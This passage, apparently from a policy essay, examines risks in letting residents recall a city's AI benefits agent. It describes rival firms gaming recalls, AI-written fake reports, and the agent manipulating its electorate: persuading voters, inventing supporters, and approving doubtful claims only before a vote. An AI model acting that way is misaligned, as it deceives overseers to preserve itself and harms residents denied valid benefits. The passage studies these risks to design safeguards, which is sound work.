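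Recall is also open to manipulation. In Peru, defeated candidates started recalls to win the office for themselves, and a company that lost the contract for the benefits agent might start one to win the contract. Giving the work to the city's own caseworkers after a recall would remove most of the incentive to do this, as Peru's 2015 reform did by ending elections for the vacant seats.

Fake reports are a more immediate danger. In an ordinary week, 36 of them would suspend the agent in the example, and software could write that many in seconds. The city could accept only reports that match a real decision, and only one signature from each verified resident. But Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) warn in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that measures against a surge of requests from AI agents can also make services harder for some people to reach, so the checks would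 have to be simple. The city would also have to keep residents' names from the officials who pay the benefits.

The agent may also manipulate the people who judge it. Chandra and colleagues call this their central open problem, because an agent could persuade its electorate, invent supporters or behave well only while seeking renewal. A benefits agent might approve doubtful claims in the month before a vote and refuse valid ones afterwards. Unannounced checks throughout the year would make this harder to hide, and the city could bar the agent from contacting residents about the recall. Residents could still vote to keep an agent because it had been generous to them.
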